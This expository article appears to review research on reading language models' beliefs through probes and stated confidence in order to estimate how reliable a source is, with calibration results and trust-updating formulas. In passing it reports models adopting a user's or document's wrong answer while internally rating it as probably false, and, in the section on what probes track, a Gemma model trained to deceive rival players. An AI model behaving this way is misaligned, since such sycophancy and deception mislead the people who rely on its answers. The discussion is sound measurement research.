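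Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes on about 4,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 580 attempts at problems from other competitions. They compared each probe with the best of the alternatives, which included token probabilities and stated confidence after isotonic rescaling.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Best alternative AUROC | Probe ECE | Best alternative ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
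| Qwen3-8B with calibration training | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

The second model had been trained with rewards for well-calibrated stated confidence. The probe still ranked its answers better than its stated confidence did, but the stated confidence was slightly better calibrated after rescaling. So a probe may detect errors on unfamiliar problems better without giving better probabilities.

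In another experiment, the researchers removed one news article at a time from the prompts of 354 questions and measured how much the stated forecast and the written reasoning changed. If the reasoning faithfully explained the forecast, it should have changed most where the forecast moved most. Across 1,303 removals, the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22. In 107 of the 460 cases where the forecast moved by more than 0.05, the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance.

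The probe's output followed the forecasts more closely, with a correlation of 0.57, and it moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. The two correlations aren't quite comparable, because the 0.57 also covers 489 cases in which the researchers inserted a misleading article, which the model usually adopted and openly cited. But in the 107 removals that left no trace in the reasoning, the probe still moved in the right direction 79% of the time. This makes a probe useful for detecting a document's influence on a model, and it is another reason to take the readings closed-book.

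Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, carried out the work with Eternis, so both companies had a stake in the result. Goodfire's AI research platform, Silico, ran the experiments autonomously with human feedback, and the researchers say they reviewed all the designs, scripts and findings. They acknowledge that the problems used to train one mathematics probe overlapped with the model's training data. They checked for exact duplicates between the forecasting sets but didn't rule out differently worded questions about the same event.

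### Other subjects and newer models

Probes sometimes stay calibrated on new material. Xi and colleagues trained a probe on trivia questions, where its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.015 for Qwen3-14B. On the three other factual datasets, its ECE was 0.014, 0.078 and 0.075 without any correction. On mathematics problems, it still ranked answers well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

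Probes perform worse the more the questions differ from their training data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) tested probes trained on medical exam questions, using four open models. AUROC fell by only 0.03 on medical specialties absent from the training data and by about 0.10 when the same questions were reworded as patients or clinicians might write them. On two other collections of medical exam questions it fell by 0.12 and 0.21, and differences in question format didn't explain the drop. A probe that works on one set of medical questions may therefore fail on another. The probes' raw scores were also severely miscalibrated, so they would need rescaling before being used as probabilities.

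Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes and scored how well they identified unreliable answers, where 1 is the best possible score and 0 is chance. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the simplest probes scored 0.63 when trained on the same collection as the test data, 0.46 when trained on a range of other collections, and 0.26 when trained on a single other collection. The probability of the answer tokens scored 0.57 without any training, which makes it a sensible baseline for short answers, but it did no better than chance on long ones. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) reports an average AUROC loss of 0.299 when hidden-state probes moved to a new domain.

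A probe can have a high AUROC across many questions and still be poor at telling right from wrong answers to any one of them. Xi and colleagues found that their probe mostly separated questions the model could answer from questions it couldn't. When they compared right and wrong answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.65 for Qwen3-14B and 0.64 for a second model. This within-question AUROC is the relevant one when a source contradicts the model, because the two give different answers to the same question. The known-answer set should therefore include some questions with several competing answers, and one should calculate AUROC within each question as well as across the whole set.

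Most of the leading models are closed, so outsiders can check their stated confidence but can't train probes on them. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069, GPT-5 0.067 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.086, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.344. A human tester was better calibrated than any of the models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found larger errors, of 0.12 to 0.13, when GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 filled gaps in proofs. At its highest level of confidence, though, GPT-5.2 was off by less than 0.01. The best models' stated confidence may therefore need only a small correction on some subjects, but their scores on one task don't show which ones.

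### Confidence with documents in the prompt

More recent models have also been overconfident when answering from documents. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models 41 questions about invented financial and insurance documents and asked each question three times. Even when given only the documents needed for the answer, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90% for all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of its answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated. When it stated at least 90%, its confidence averaged 94.5% and it was right 95% of the time. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, Fable 5's accuracy in that range fell to 89%, but its average confidence fell only to 93.5%. The automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, so the true overconfidence is probably somewhat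 smaller.

Misleading documents can stop a model's confidence from tracking its accuracy. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was above 0.4 for every model. To find out why, the study compared prompts that contained only a correct passage with prompts that added two others. When the added passages supported a wrong answer, ECE rose by 31.6% in one model and 35.1% in another, while average confidence hardly changed. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla) also found that misleading context often led to confident wrong answers. Its probes, which gave extra weight to tokens where the model was uncertain, were better at detecting these errors.

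According to probability theory, supporting evidence should raise a model's confidence, contrary evidence should lower it and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested this on two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Both became more confident when given good supporting evidence. But irrelevant text lowered GPT-4o's average confidence on science questions from 0.925 to 0.861, and faulty explanations of mathematics problems raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. When a text contained both the correct evidence and sentences contradicting it, GPT-4o was almost as confident (0.977) as with the correct evidence alone (0.986).

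In Liu and colleagues' experiments, irrelevant text had the opposite effect and raised average confidence. They had left a correct passage in the prompt, which may explain the difference.

Irrelevant documents can also stop a model from answering. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues found that open models given ten irrelevant passages refused many questions they could answer without them. On an English question set, the Brier score for agreement among repeated answers was 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages, and 0.026 when one of the ten was helpful. The scores leave out refusals, so they understate the harm. Someone using the model to judge a source could mistake a needless refusal for ignorance and miss a useful belief.

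Calibration therefore depends on the type of prompt as well as the signal. A correction fitted to closed-book readings doesn't apply to readings taken with documents present, and a good calibration score with helpful documents is weak evidence that the signal is calibrated on closed-book prompts or with documents in general.

### The questions a source chooses

A signal can pass every test so far and still fail on a particular source, because ECE averages over all the questions in the set. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level. But 900 of the answers are about general knowledge, where it is right 85% of the time, and 100 are about local building rules, where it is right 35% of the time. For a website that covers only building rules, a confidence of 0.8 therefore means a 35% chance of being right, and a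 site with no errors would contradict most of the model's answers on that topic at that confidence.

*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) looked for such patterns in 12 models on four datasets, without deciding in advance which topics to compare. Its method learns to place questions with similar calibration errors close together, then averages y − p, the outcome minus the confidence, over each neighbourhood. The model is overconfident where this average is negative and underconfident where it is positive. Of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, 18 had a region where calibration error exceeded the overall figure by at least 0.06. In those 18, the worst region contained 41% of the test questions on average.

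Ordinary rescaling can't fix this, because it makes the same adjustment to all claims with the same confidence. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that isotonic regression and temperature scaling (which divides the log-odds by a constant) improved calibration overall but often made it worse in regions where it had been good. Correcting each region separately worked better. In several model families, the differences in calibration between regions grew with model size, so larger models may need this check more.

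Matching the topic may still not be enough. A column that corrects popular myths about nutrition covers the same subject as a nutrition textbook, but it focuses on questions that most people get wrong, and a model trained on what people write will often get them wrong too. The usual confidence signals may not reveal these errors. Xi and colleagues found that when Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question regardless of the order of the options, every confidence signal they tested stayed between 0.65 and 0.89. A dishonest source could exploit this by making claims mainly about questions on which it expects the model to be confidently wrong.

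The best protection is to draw the known-answer set from the questions the source addresses. Only the questions should come from the source, and the answers should be picked at random, as in the second step of the check. Suppose the set used the source's own claims instead, the model gave each one 0.7, and the source was always right. A reliability table would show that claims at 0.7 are true 100% of the time, and the model would seem badly underconfident. Rescaling would then turn 0.7 into 1, mixing the source's reliability into the signal that is supposed to measure it.

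Anyone who has verified the answers to questions a source covers can use them to score the source directly. A source that is right on 40 of 50 questions is about 80% reliable, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and the model's beliefs add little to that estimate. The beliefs are more useful when there are many similar sources and only enough time to verify a few questions from each. For example, five questions from each of 20 nutrition websites are too few to rate any one site, but all 100 together can be used to check the model's calibration.

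## Taking the reading before the source can change it

Even a well-calibrated belief signal is of little use for judging a source that the model has already read, because the source has influenced the signal.

In the earlier example, a model agrees with a 90% reliable source on 74% of questions and with a 60% reliable one on 56%. If the model sees the source's answer first and adopts it in 70% of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed, agreement rises to 92% and 87%, and the gap between the two sources shrinks from 18 percentage points to about 5. If the model always adopts the source's answer, both sources look perfect. Models often shift towards an answer they find in the prompt, and according to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), they do so whether or not the user claims to believe that answer.

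### A separate closed-book pass

The remedy is to take the reading from a prompt that contains nothing from the source. One can do this even after the model has read the source's claim, because reading a document doesn't change the model's weights. A fresh prompt will still produce the answer the model would have given without the claim.

1. Turn the source's claim into a neutral question, leaving out the source's name, arguments and evidence.
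2. Start a new conversation with web search, tools and stored memory switched off.
3. Record the probabilities of all the likely answers. If the model has to see the source's answer in order to rate it, list it among the alternatives in random order.
4. Save these numbers, and only then give the model the document.

The instruction can be short. Pham Van and Tran told the model only that it answers questions from its own learned knowledge, and specified the answer format. Experiments on knowledge conflicts often keep only the questions a model can answer unaided, as Luo and colleagues did. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) also requires the model to answer four paraphrases of each question correctly. Someone judging a real source can't filter this way without knowing the answers, but can average the readings over several paraphrases.

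A closed-book reading requires an extra pass through the model, but the same reading can be used for every source that answers the question. A more serious limitation is that it gives no useful belief about facts the model can get only from the documents it is given, such as yesterday's court ruling or a company's limit on travel expenses.

A model can be much less accurate when it answers without a source, even on public facts. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,250 questions with documents they had altered to mislead it. The model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly with these documents and only 44.7% without any, presumably because the altered documents still contained useful information.

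A fresh prompt also doesn't correct the model's own mistakes. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) collected 81 trivia answers that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, got wrong and then got wrong again when asked to reconsider. Starting a new conversation corrected none of them. If the source's text was in the model's training data, it has already influenced the closed-book reading.

### How context changes a truth probe

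If a model's activations still mark a document's false claim as false while the model repeats it, a probe could read the model's belief with the document in context, which might make the separate pass unnecessary.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* offers some evidence that training can change what a model says far more than what a probe reads. Researchers trained the open model Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical characters who held beliefs now known to be false. The model took on the characters convincingly, but the probe's score for those beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. When challenged, the model defended the beliefs just 14% of the time.

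But playing a character is different from reading evidence. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) trained probes on four models and tested them on school science questions. One question was when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The probe rates a proposed answer, with or without premises such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere." In Llama 2 7B, one probe trained without premises gave an average probability of 0.50 across all answers when tested without premises. When premises were included, the average was 0.78 for right answers and 0.24 for wrong ones.

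A reasoner should respond to relevant premises, but the probe also responded to irrelevant ones. Strings of random characters moved its output as much as the relevant premises did, and unrelated sentences moved it about 90% as much. Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved these effects. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe ignored the premises and still did better than chance.

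They also shifted Llama 2 13B's activations for the premises towards "false" along the probe's direction. This lowered the probability of conclusions that followed from the premises, by about 10 percentage points at most, and raised the probability of conclusions the premises contradicted. A document's other statements can therefore affect the reading too, which is a reason to remove the whole document from the prompt and not just the disputed sentence.

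Newer models may distinguish better between relevant and irrelevant text. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the direction that separates true from false completions in four models, with and without a document. Relevant documents generally changed this direction, or the distance between true and false completions, more than irrelevant or random text did. But they calculated a new direction for each condition, so their result doesn't show that an existing probe would ignore irrelevant text. They also found larger changes when a document contradicted the model's knowledge than when it agreed with it. The reading matters most when the source and the model disagree, so this is likely to make a reading taken with the document present least reliable when it is most needed.

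A conversation can even reverse a probe's readings. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers. They then inserted a prewritten conversation in which the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Afterwards, the probe rated false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, and Gemma's own accuracy on these questions fell from 77.8% to 0%. On general questions, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 99% to 95% and the probe's readings stayed roughly the same, so a test that used only general questions would have missed the reversal.

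Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the model was adapting to a role rather than changing its beliefs. When they had it argue both sides of a debate about its own consciousness, the readings swung back and forth. The readings moved much less with stories clearly marked as fiction, and in conversations with the smallest model they tried. It isn't obvious why Gemma's readings reversed while Llama's barely moved in the role-play study, but it may be because the inserted conversation made Gemma appear to have asserted the claims itself. An ordinary retrieved document may have a weaker effect. Still, the result is a good reason to take the closed-book reading in a new conversation, since asking before the model opens the document isn't enough if the user has already discussed the topic with it.

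### Following one probe after the user replies

In October 2026, Tran tested whether a probe still measures the same thing after a user contradicts the model. He trained the probe on a model's first answers to short factual questions, then froze it while the user replied. On Qwen2.5-7B, when the user insisted on a wrong answer, the probe became much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the AUROC of four signals before and after that reply.

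| Signal | First answer | After the user insists on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| Probability of the answer tokens | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Probability of "true" when asked about the answer | 0.852 | 0.862 |

The last signal held up best. When the model replaced a right answer with the user's wrong one, this probability fell by 0.85 on average, so the model was repeating an answer it rated as probably false.

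By contrast, when the user asked the model to answer again without giving it new information, the probe's score rose by 0.32 on answers that were wrong and stayed wrong. Tran concludes that the probe had come to follow the answer the model was keeping, whether or not it was true.

That conclusion is limited to a few models. On questions the probe hadn't seen in training, Llama 3 8B also showed the rise, but four other models didn't show it reliably. The analysis was also exploratory, and of the two predictions Tran registered in advance, one failed and the other was inconclusive. The results still show that good discrimination on first answers doesn't guarantee it later in the conversation.

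The prompt's format can also change a reading. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* applies a probe trained on plain text to statements in chat format. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe still ranked true statements above false ones at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Even at layer 56, the chat format shifted the scores, so the paper reports differences between scores instead of their absolute values.

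Such an offset can look like persuasion. Suppose the chat format lowers every reading by 1.5 in log-odds. A claim with a reading of 0.60 in plain text will then have a reading of 0.25 in chat, even if the document has had no effect. The closed-book reading and any reading compared with it therefore need the same format.

### Can an earlier layer avoid the document's influence?

Another idea is to keep the document in the prompt and read the belief from a middle layer, before the document's answer overrides it. Researchers often study this with the *logit lens*, which converts the hidden state after any layer into word probabilities, using the step the model normally applies after its last layer.

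In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models examples of a classification task with the wrong labels, then asked them to classify a new text. With these examples, GPT-J, an early open model, averaged 37.4% accuracy over 14 tasks. Switching off all the layers after the 16th raised this to 47.7%. With correctly labelled examples, the same change made little difference (65.5% and 64.0%). Much of the lost accuracy was due to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Removing five late heads that copied the false labels closed 38.9% of the gap between prompts with correct and incorrect labels.

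More recent work also finds that conflicts peak late in the network. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a sharp rise in confidence in the late layers when examples conflict. *When Context Misleads* (2026) identifies neurons in Qwen3-4B that favour the answer suggested by misleading examples, mostly in layers 33 to 35.

But the middle layers don't always contain a belief that the prompt hasn't affected. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B after a user had endorsed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The user's answer became dominant at about layer 19. The model came to favour the right answer in its later layers when the user gave no opinion, but after the user endorsed a wrong answer, it didn't strongly prefer the right one at any layer, so reading an earlier layer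 would not have recovered it.

Late layers can also do the reverse, replacing a right answer from the document with a wrong one from the model's memory. *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) examined 500 knowledge conflicts and found that in 282 of them the document's right answer ranked first at some layer but wasn't the final answer. In 128 of these, it lost first place only at the very end.

So a right answer in a middle layer may come from the model's knowledge or from the document. Ma and colleagues could identify the suppressed answers as right because they had the answer key. Someone judging a source has no answer key, so they can't tell from the change between layers whether the model has dropped a true belief or a false one. But Adarsh and colleagues found that the truth directions with and without a document were most alike in the middle layers, though never identical. If a separate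 pass is impossible, a middle layer is therefore a reasonable place to look, provided it has passed the checks below.

### What the probe learned to follow

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026) shows how a probe can appear to measure truth while measuring something else. Jayabahu gave models a secret value, 0 or 1, and set up a game in which they should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these cases could be tracking either.

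The true value and the expected answer differ when the model talks to a rival. In a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned through rewards to deceive every rival, a probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value. This is far worse than guessing because the probe ranked the cases almost perfectly by the expected answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. They therefore contained the true value, but the first probe's training cases couldn't show whether it was tracking that or the expected answer.

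The comparison is limited because the second probe had about twice as many training examples and may have been reading a stored copy of the secret value, which was written in the prompt. The reversal also didn't occur in two other models, which gave rivals the same answer every time. In those models, probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969.

The same ambiguity arises when someone trains a probe only on questions accompanied by accurate documents. The truth, the document's answer and the expected answer are then the same, so a probe that learned to follow the document would look accurate until a document was wrong. The training set should therefore also include questions with wrong documents and questions with no document, all labelled according to the truth. This helps only with the kinds of context the training set covers. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe on data that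 included prompts telling the model to give opposite answers, but the chakra conversation still reversed the probe's readings.

Retraining a probe for every prompt can also make comparisons between prompts misleading. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 versions of its instructions. When the model faced a rival, probes retrained for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Most of the apparent change in the model was a change in the probe. A comparison between prompts should therefore use one probe throughout, but Tran's results show that the probe needs testing in each kind of prompt.

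### Asking for the model's own view with the document visible

It takes less compute to leave the document in the prompt and ask the model to set it aside. In May 2026, Chen and colleagues used a prompt that has the model state the document's answer, state its own, compare the two, identify the statement that causes any conflict, and give a final answer. This raised Gemini's accuracy with the altered documents from 63.0% to 78.1%. A simpler instruction to override the document where it contradicts established facts raised it to 73.5%.

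The method is useful for answering questions, but in its second step the model gives its "own" answer with the document already visible, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so that answer isn't a closed-book reading. They measured what the model knew in a separate test without documents. Pham Van and Tran also used a separate closed-book prompt, which contains no facts. Another of their prompts includes retrieved facts and asks the model to note which ones agree with its own knowledge and which contradict it.

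If a model reports the document's answer as its own under such a prompt, it may have already held that belief or have just adopted it from the document. Counting this as independent agreement would raise trust in the source without good reason. A reported disagreement is somewhat more informative, because the model has kept a different answer despite seeing the document. Its confidence in that answer may still have shifted.

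### Checking for contamination

Software can leak a source into a supposedly closed-book prompt through a search result, a summary of the conversation or stored memory. One check is to save the complete prompt and search it for the source's text, name or answer. Another is to change the document and see whether the reading changes. The premises that Schouten and colleagues varied are a good template for the second check. The table gives invented readings for one claim that the source asserts.

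| Document given to the system | Closed-book reading | Reading with the document visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The source's document | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| The same document with the claim reversed | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| An unrelated document of the same length | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Random characters of the same length | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The closed-book readings differ only by the small amounts expected from repeating the same measurement. In the last column, reversing the claim moves the reading from 0.75 to 0.12, so the reading depends heavily on what the document asserts. The unrelated document and the random characters raise the reading by 0.08 and 0.06 simply because they add text to the prompt. If only these two had changed the reading, the likely cause would be the prompt's format or length rather than the source's claim.

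The test should cover many claims on the source's topic, because some readings may hold steady by chance. It should compare the average change with the variation between repeated runs on an identical prompt. A test of a probe should also include documents known to be wrong. If the AUROC is high with accurate documents and below 0.5 with wrong ones, the probe's readings are following what the document says.

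Subtracting the average change won't correct a contaminated reading, because the size of the change depends on the claim and on whether the document contradicts the model. It is safer to discard the reading, fix the leak and run the closed-book pass again.

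## Calculating a source's reliability from agreement and disagreement

In the closed-book pass, the model assigns a probability to each of the source's claims before reading the source. One can estimate the source's reliability from these probabilities in a single calculation over all the claims, or revise the estimate after each claim. The single calculation is simpler and shows how much data the method needs.

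### Many claims at once

Take a set of yes-or-no questions that both the model and the source have answered. The model is right with probability a, which we know from the known-answer set, and the source is right with an unknown probability r. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability ar and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − r). They agree in both cases, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The expected rate of agreement is therefore:

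A = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

Solving for r gives:

r = (A + a − 1)/(2a − 1)

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and agrees with a website on 62 of 100 questions. The website's estimated reliability is then (0.62 + 0.8 − 1)/(1.6 − 1) = 0.42/0.6, or about 70%.

Using the agreement rate itself as the score, instead of applying the formula, can misstate a source's reliability. The table shows the results when the model is right 80% of the time.

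| Source's reliability | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 |

Raw agreement with the model understates the accuracy of every source that is better than chance, and it understates the best sources most. If the model is right 80% of the time, a website that is right 95% of the time agrees with it on only 77% of questions. Someone who took 77% as the website's accuracy would rank it below the model, although it makes a quarter as many mistakes.

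Even a perfect source should agree with this model only 80% of the time. If agreement reaches 85%, the formula gives an impossible reliability of 1.08. This can easily happen by chance with a few dozen claims, but with several hundred it suggests that a is wrong or that the model and the source share errors. In that case, it's better to look for the cause than to round the result down to 1.

### How many claims it takes

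The agreement rate comes from a limited number of claims, n, and the formula magnifies its sampling error. The standard error of the estimate is:

√(A(1 − A)/n)/(2a − 1)

With 100 claims, a = 0.8 and A = 0.62, the standard error is 0.049/0.6, or about 0.08, so the website's reliability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.86. If the model were right only 55% of the time, the same website would agree with it on 52% of claims. The standard error would then be 0.050/0.1, or about 0.5, which is too large for the estimate of 0.7 to be useful. Reducing the error to 0.08 would take about 3,800 claims.

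Questions with more options help a weak model. With k options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, two wrong answers match only one time in k − 1, so the formulas become:

A = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)/(k − 1)

r = [A − (1 − a)/(k − 1)]/[a − (1 − a)/(k − 1)]

A model that is right on 55% of four-option questions is far better than chance, and the standard error for 100 claims is 0.12, compared with 0.5 when the same accuracy is on two-option questions. But wrong answers are rarely spread evenly across the wrong options. If one wrong option is especially tempting, the model and the source will often both choose it, and the formula will overestimate the source's reliability.

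The accuracy a is also an estimate. Estimating it from 100 known answers raises the standard error in the website example only from 0.081 to 0.085, so the number of claims from the source usually limits precision more than the number of known answers does.

### Different error rates for true and false claims

A model may accept true claims more readily than it rejects false ones, and then a single accuracy figure gives the wrong answer. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, deal with the same problem in a different setting, where one language model grades another's answers. They use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests. It has two accuracy figures: q1, the probability that the judge accepts a true claim, and q0, the probability that it rejects a false one. If A is the share of the source's claims that the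 model accepts, then:

r = (A + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1)

When q0 and q1 both equal a, this is the formula above. Suppose instead that the model accepts 90% of true claims and rejects 70% of false ones, so it is still right 80% of the time on a set that is half true and half false. If a source has a reliability of 0.70, the model accepts 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72% of its claims. The simple formula with a = 0.8 would then estimate the source's reliability as 0.87, while the formula with two rates gives the correct 0.70.

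This correction costs some precision, because each rate comes from only part of the known-answer set. If m1 of the known claims are true and m0 are false, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as:

[A(1 − A)/n + (1 − r)² q0(1 − q0)/m0 + r² q1(1 − q1)/m1]/(q0 + q1 − 1)²

For the website, with both rates at 0.8 and 50 known claims of each kind, the standard error is 0.108, compared with 0.085 for a single rate. Two rates are therefore worth using only if the known-answer set shows a clear difference between them. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about ten known claims of each kind, then choosing the mix that shortens the interval most. Here, a split of 70 true and 30 false claims would lower the error only slightly, to 0.105.

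The known-answer set doesn't need the same share of true claims as the source. Lee and colleagues show that the corrected estimate stays unbiased when the shares differ, as long as q0 and q1 stay the same, so a set with half true and half false claims can be used to judge a source that is nearly always right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that one set of known answers can serve for several graded models under a similar assumption. By the same reasoning, one set could serve for 20 nutrition websites, provided the model is equally good at judging each site's claims.

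If q0 + q1 = 1, the model accepts true and false claims at the same rate, and the formula divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case from its results. When q0 + q1 is close to 1, small changes in A produce large changes in r.

### Combining beliefs with a few verified claims

If someone has verified a few of the source's own claims, the model's beliefs can sharpen the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method called PPI++, which starts from the share of verified claims that are true and then adjusts it:

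r = share true among verified claims + λ × (agreement on unverified claims − agreement on verified claims)

Suppose 14 of 20 verified claims from a website are true, or 70%. The model agrees with the website on 60% of these claims and on 65% of 500 unverified ones, which suggests that the unverified claims are true slightly more often. With λ = 0.5, the estimate of the website's reliability rises to 0.70 + 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.60) = 0.725. The method chooses λ to minimize the sampling error, and the best value is about 0.5 for a model with 80% accuracy. The standard error falls from 0.10 with the verified claims alone to about 0.085.

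The agreement formula on its own would give a standard error of about 0.04 with 500 claims, but it assumes that a is correct and the errors are independent. PPI++ needs neither assumption, because the verified claims can be used to measure how often the model and the source are wrong together. It does require the verified claims to be a random sample of the source's output. Lee and colleagues found that methods of this kind can be biased when the verified claims differ from the unverified ones, for example because someone verified only the easy ones.

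### One claim at a time

The agreement formula gives the same weight to a belief held at 0.95 as to one held at 0.6, although the stronger belief is a much better test of a source. If the signal is calibrated and the source is 70% reliable, one claim with a reading of 0.95 provides as much information about the source as 23 claims with a reading of 0.6. The formula is also of little use when the source has made only two or three claims.

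The philosopher Erik Olsson devised a model that handles both problems. It represents trust as a distribution over every possible reliability x from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the source is always wrong. Let p be the listener's belief in the claim before hearing it and M the average of the trust distribution. As von Sydow and colleagues present it, the model has two central equations. After the source asserts the claim, the new belief is:

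Mp/[Mp + (1 − M)(1 − p)]

The density of the trust distribution at each x is multiplied by:

[xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)]/[Mp + (1 − M)(1 − p)]

The multiplier's numerator is the probability that a source with reliability x would make this assertion. The multiplier shifts weight toward reliabilities that make the assertion more likely.

Suppose a speaker asserts that the Earth is flat, and the listener gives this a probability of 0.05. The listener knows nothing else about the speaker and starts with a Beta(2,1) trust distribution. Its density at reliability x is 2x, so it favours higher values, and its average is 2/3.

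1. The bottom line of both equations is 2/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.95 = 0.35. This is how likely the listener thought the assertion was.
2. The new belief is 2/3 × 0.05/0.35, or about 0.095.
3. The multiplier is (0.95 − 0.9x)/0.35. It is 2.71 for a source that is always wrong, 1.43 for one that is right half the time, and 0.14 for one that is always right.
4. Averaging x over the new distribution gives 0.52, so mean trust has fallen from 0.67 to 0.52.

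If the speaker had said that the Earth is round, mean trust would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.74. Expected claims are less informative, since a mediocre source often makes them too. If the listener has no opinion (p = 0.5), the multiplier is 1 for every x, so trust doesn't change.

### Sources that answer at random

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source answers at random, whereas the worst source in Olsson's model is always wrong. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, set it out with two numbers. One is the probability ρ that the source is reliable, in which case it is always right. The other, which we can call c, is the probability that an unreliable source would make this particular assertion whether or not it is true. After the assertion, the probability that the source is reliable is:

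ρp/[ρp + (1 − ρ)c]

Setting ρ = 1/3 and c = 1/2 makes the comparison between the two models fair, because the source then has the same two-thirds chance of being right as before. After the flat-Earth claim, the listener's belief in the claim is again 0.095, and the chance that the source will be right next time is again 0.52. The models give different results when the source makes more claims that the listener considers equally unlikely.

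| Unlikely claims so far | Expected reliability, Olsson | Expected reliability, Bovens and Hartmann |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the listener eventually ignores the source, but in Olsson's, the listener starts to believe the opposite of what the source says. After three such claims, the listener's probability for a fourth, on which it had no opinion, would fall from 0.5 to 0.35. Researchers call such a source *anti-reliable*. Believing the opposite is the right response to a habitual liar, but it is risky when the listener's own beliefs may be wrong, because an honest source that keeps correcting them looks the same as a liar.

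A claim also raises a belief less when c is higher. An advertiser will praise a product whether it is good or not, so c might be 0.9, and the advertiser's claim would raise a belief of 0.05 only to 0.08. An unreliable source that picks one of ten answers at random has a c of 0.1, and its claim would raise the same belief to 0.24.

Bovens and Hartmann's model treats a source as either perfectly reliable or random, but few real sources answer at random. Haenni and Hartmann distinguish between how a source behaves and what we know about it, and a model of this kind describes only what we know. It is still a fair description of a software tool that either works or returns garbage. Olsson's range of reliabilities is a better fit for a website that is right on some share of questions. Bovens and Hartmann's model would be too strict for such a website, because one claim known to be false would prove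 that the site isn't perfectly reliable, and the model would then have to treat it as random.

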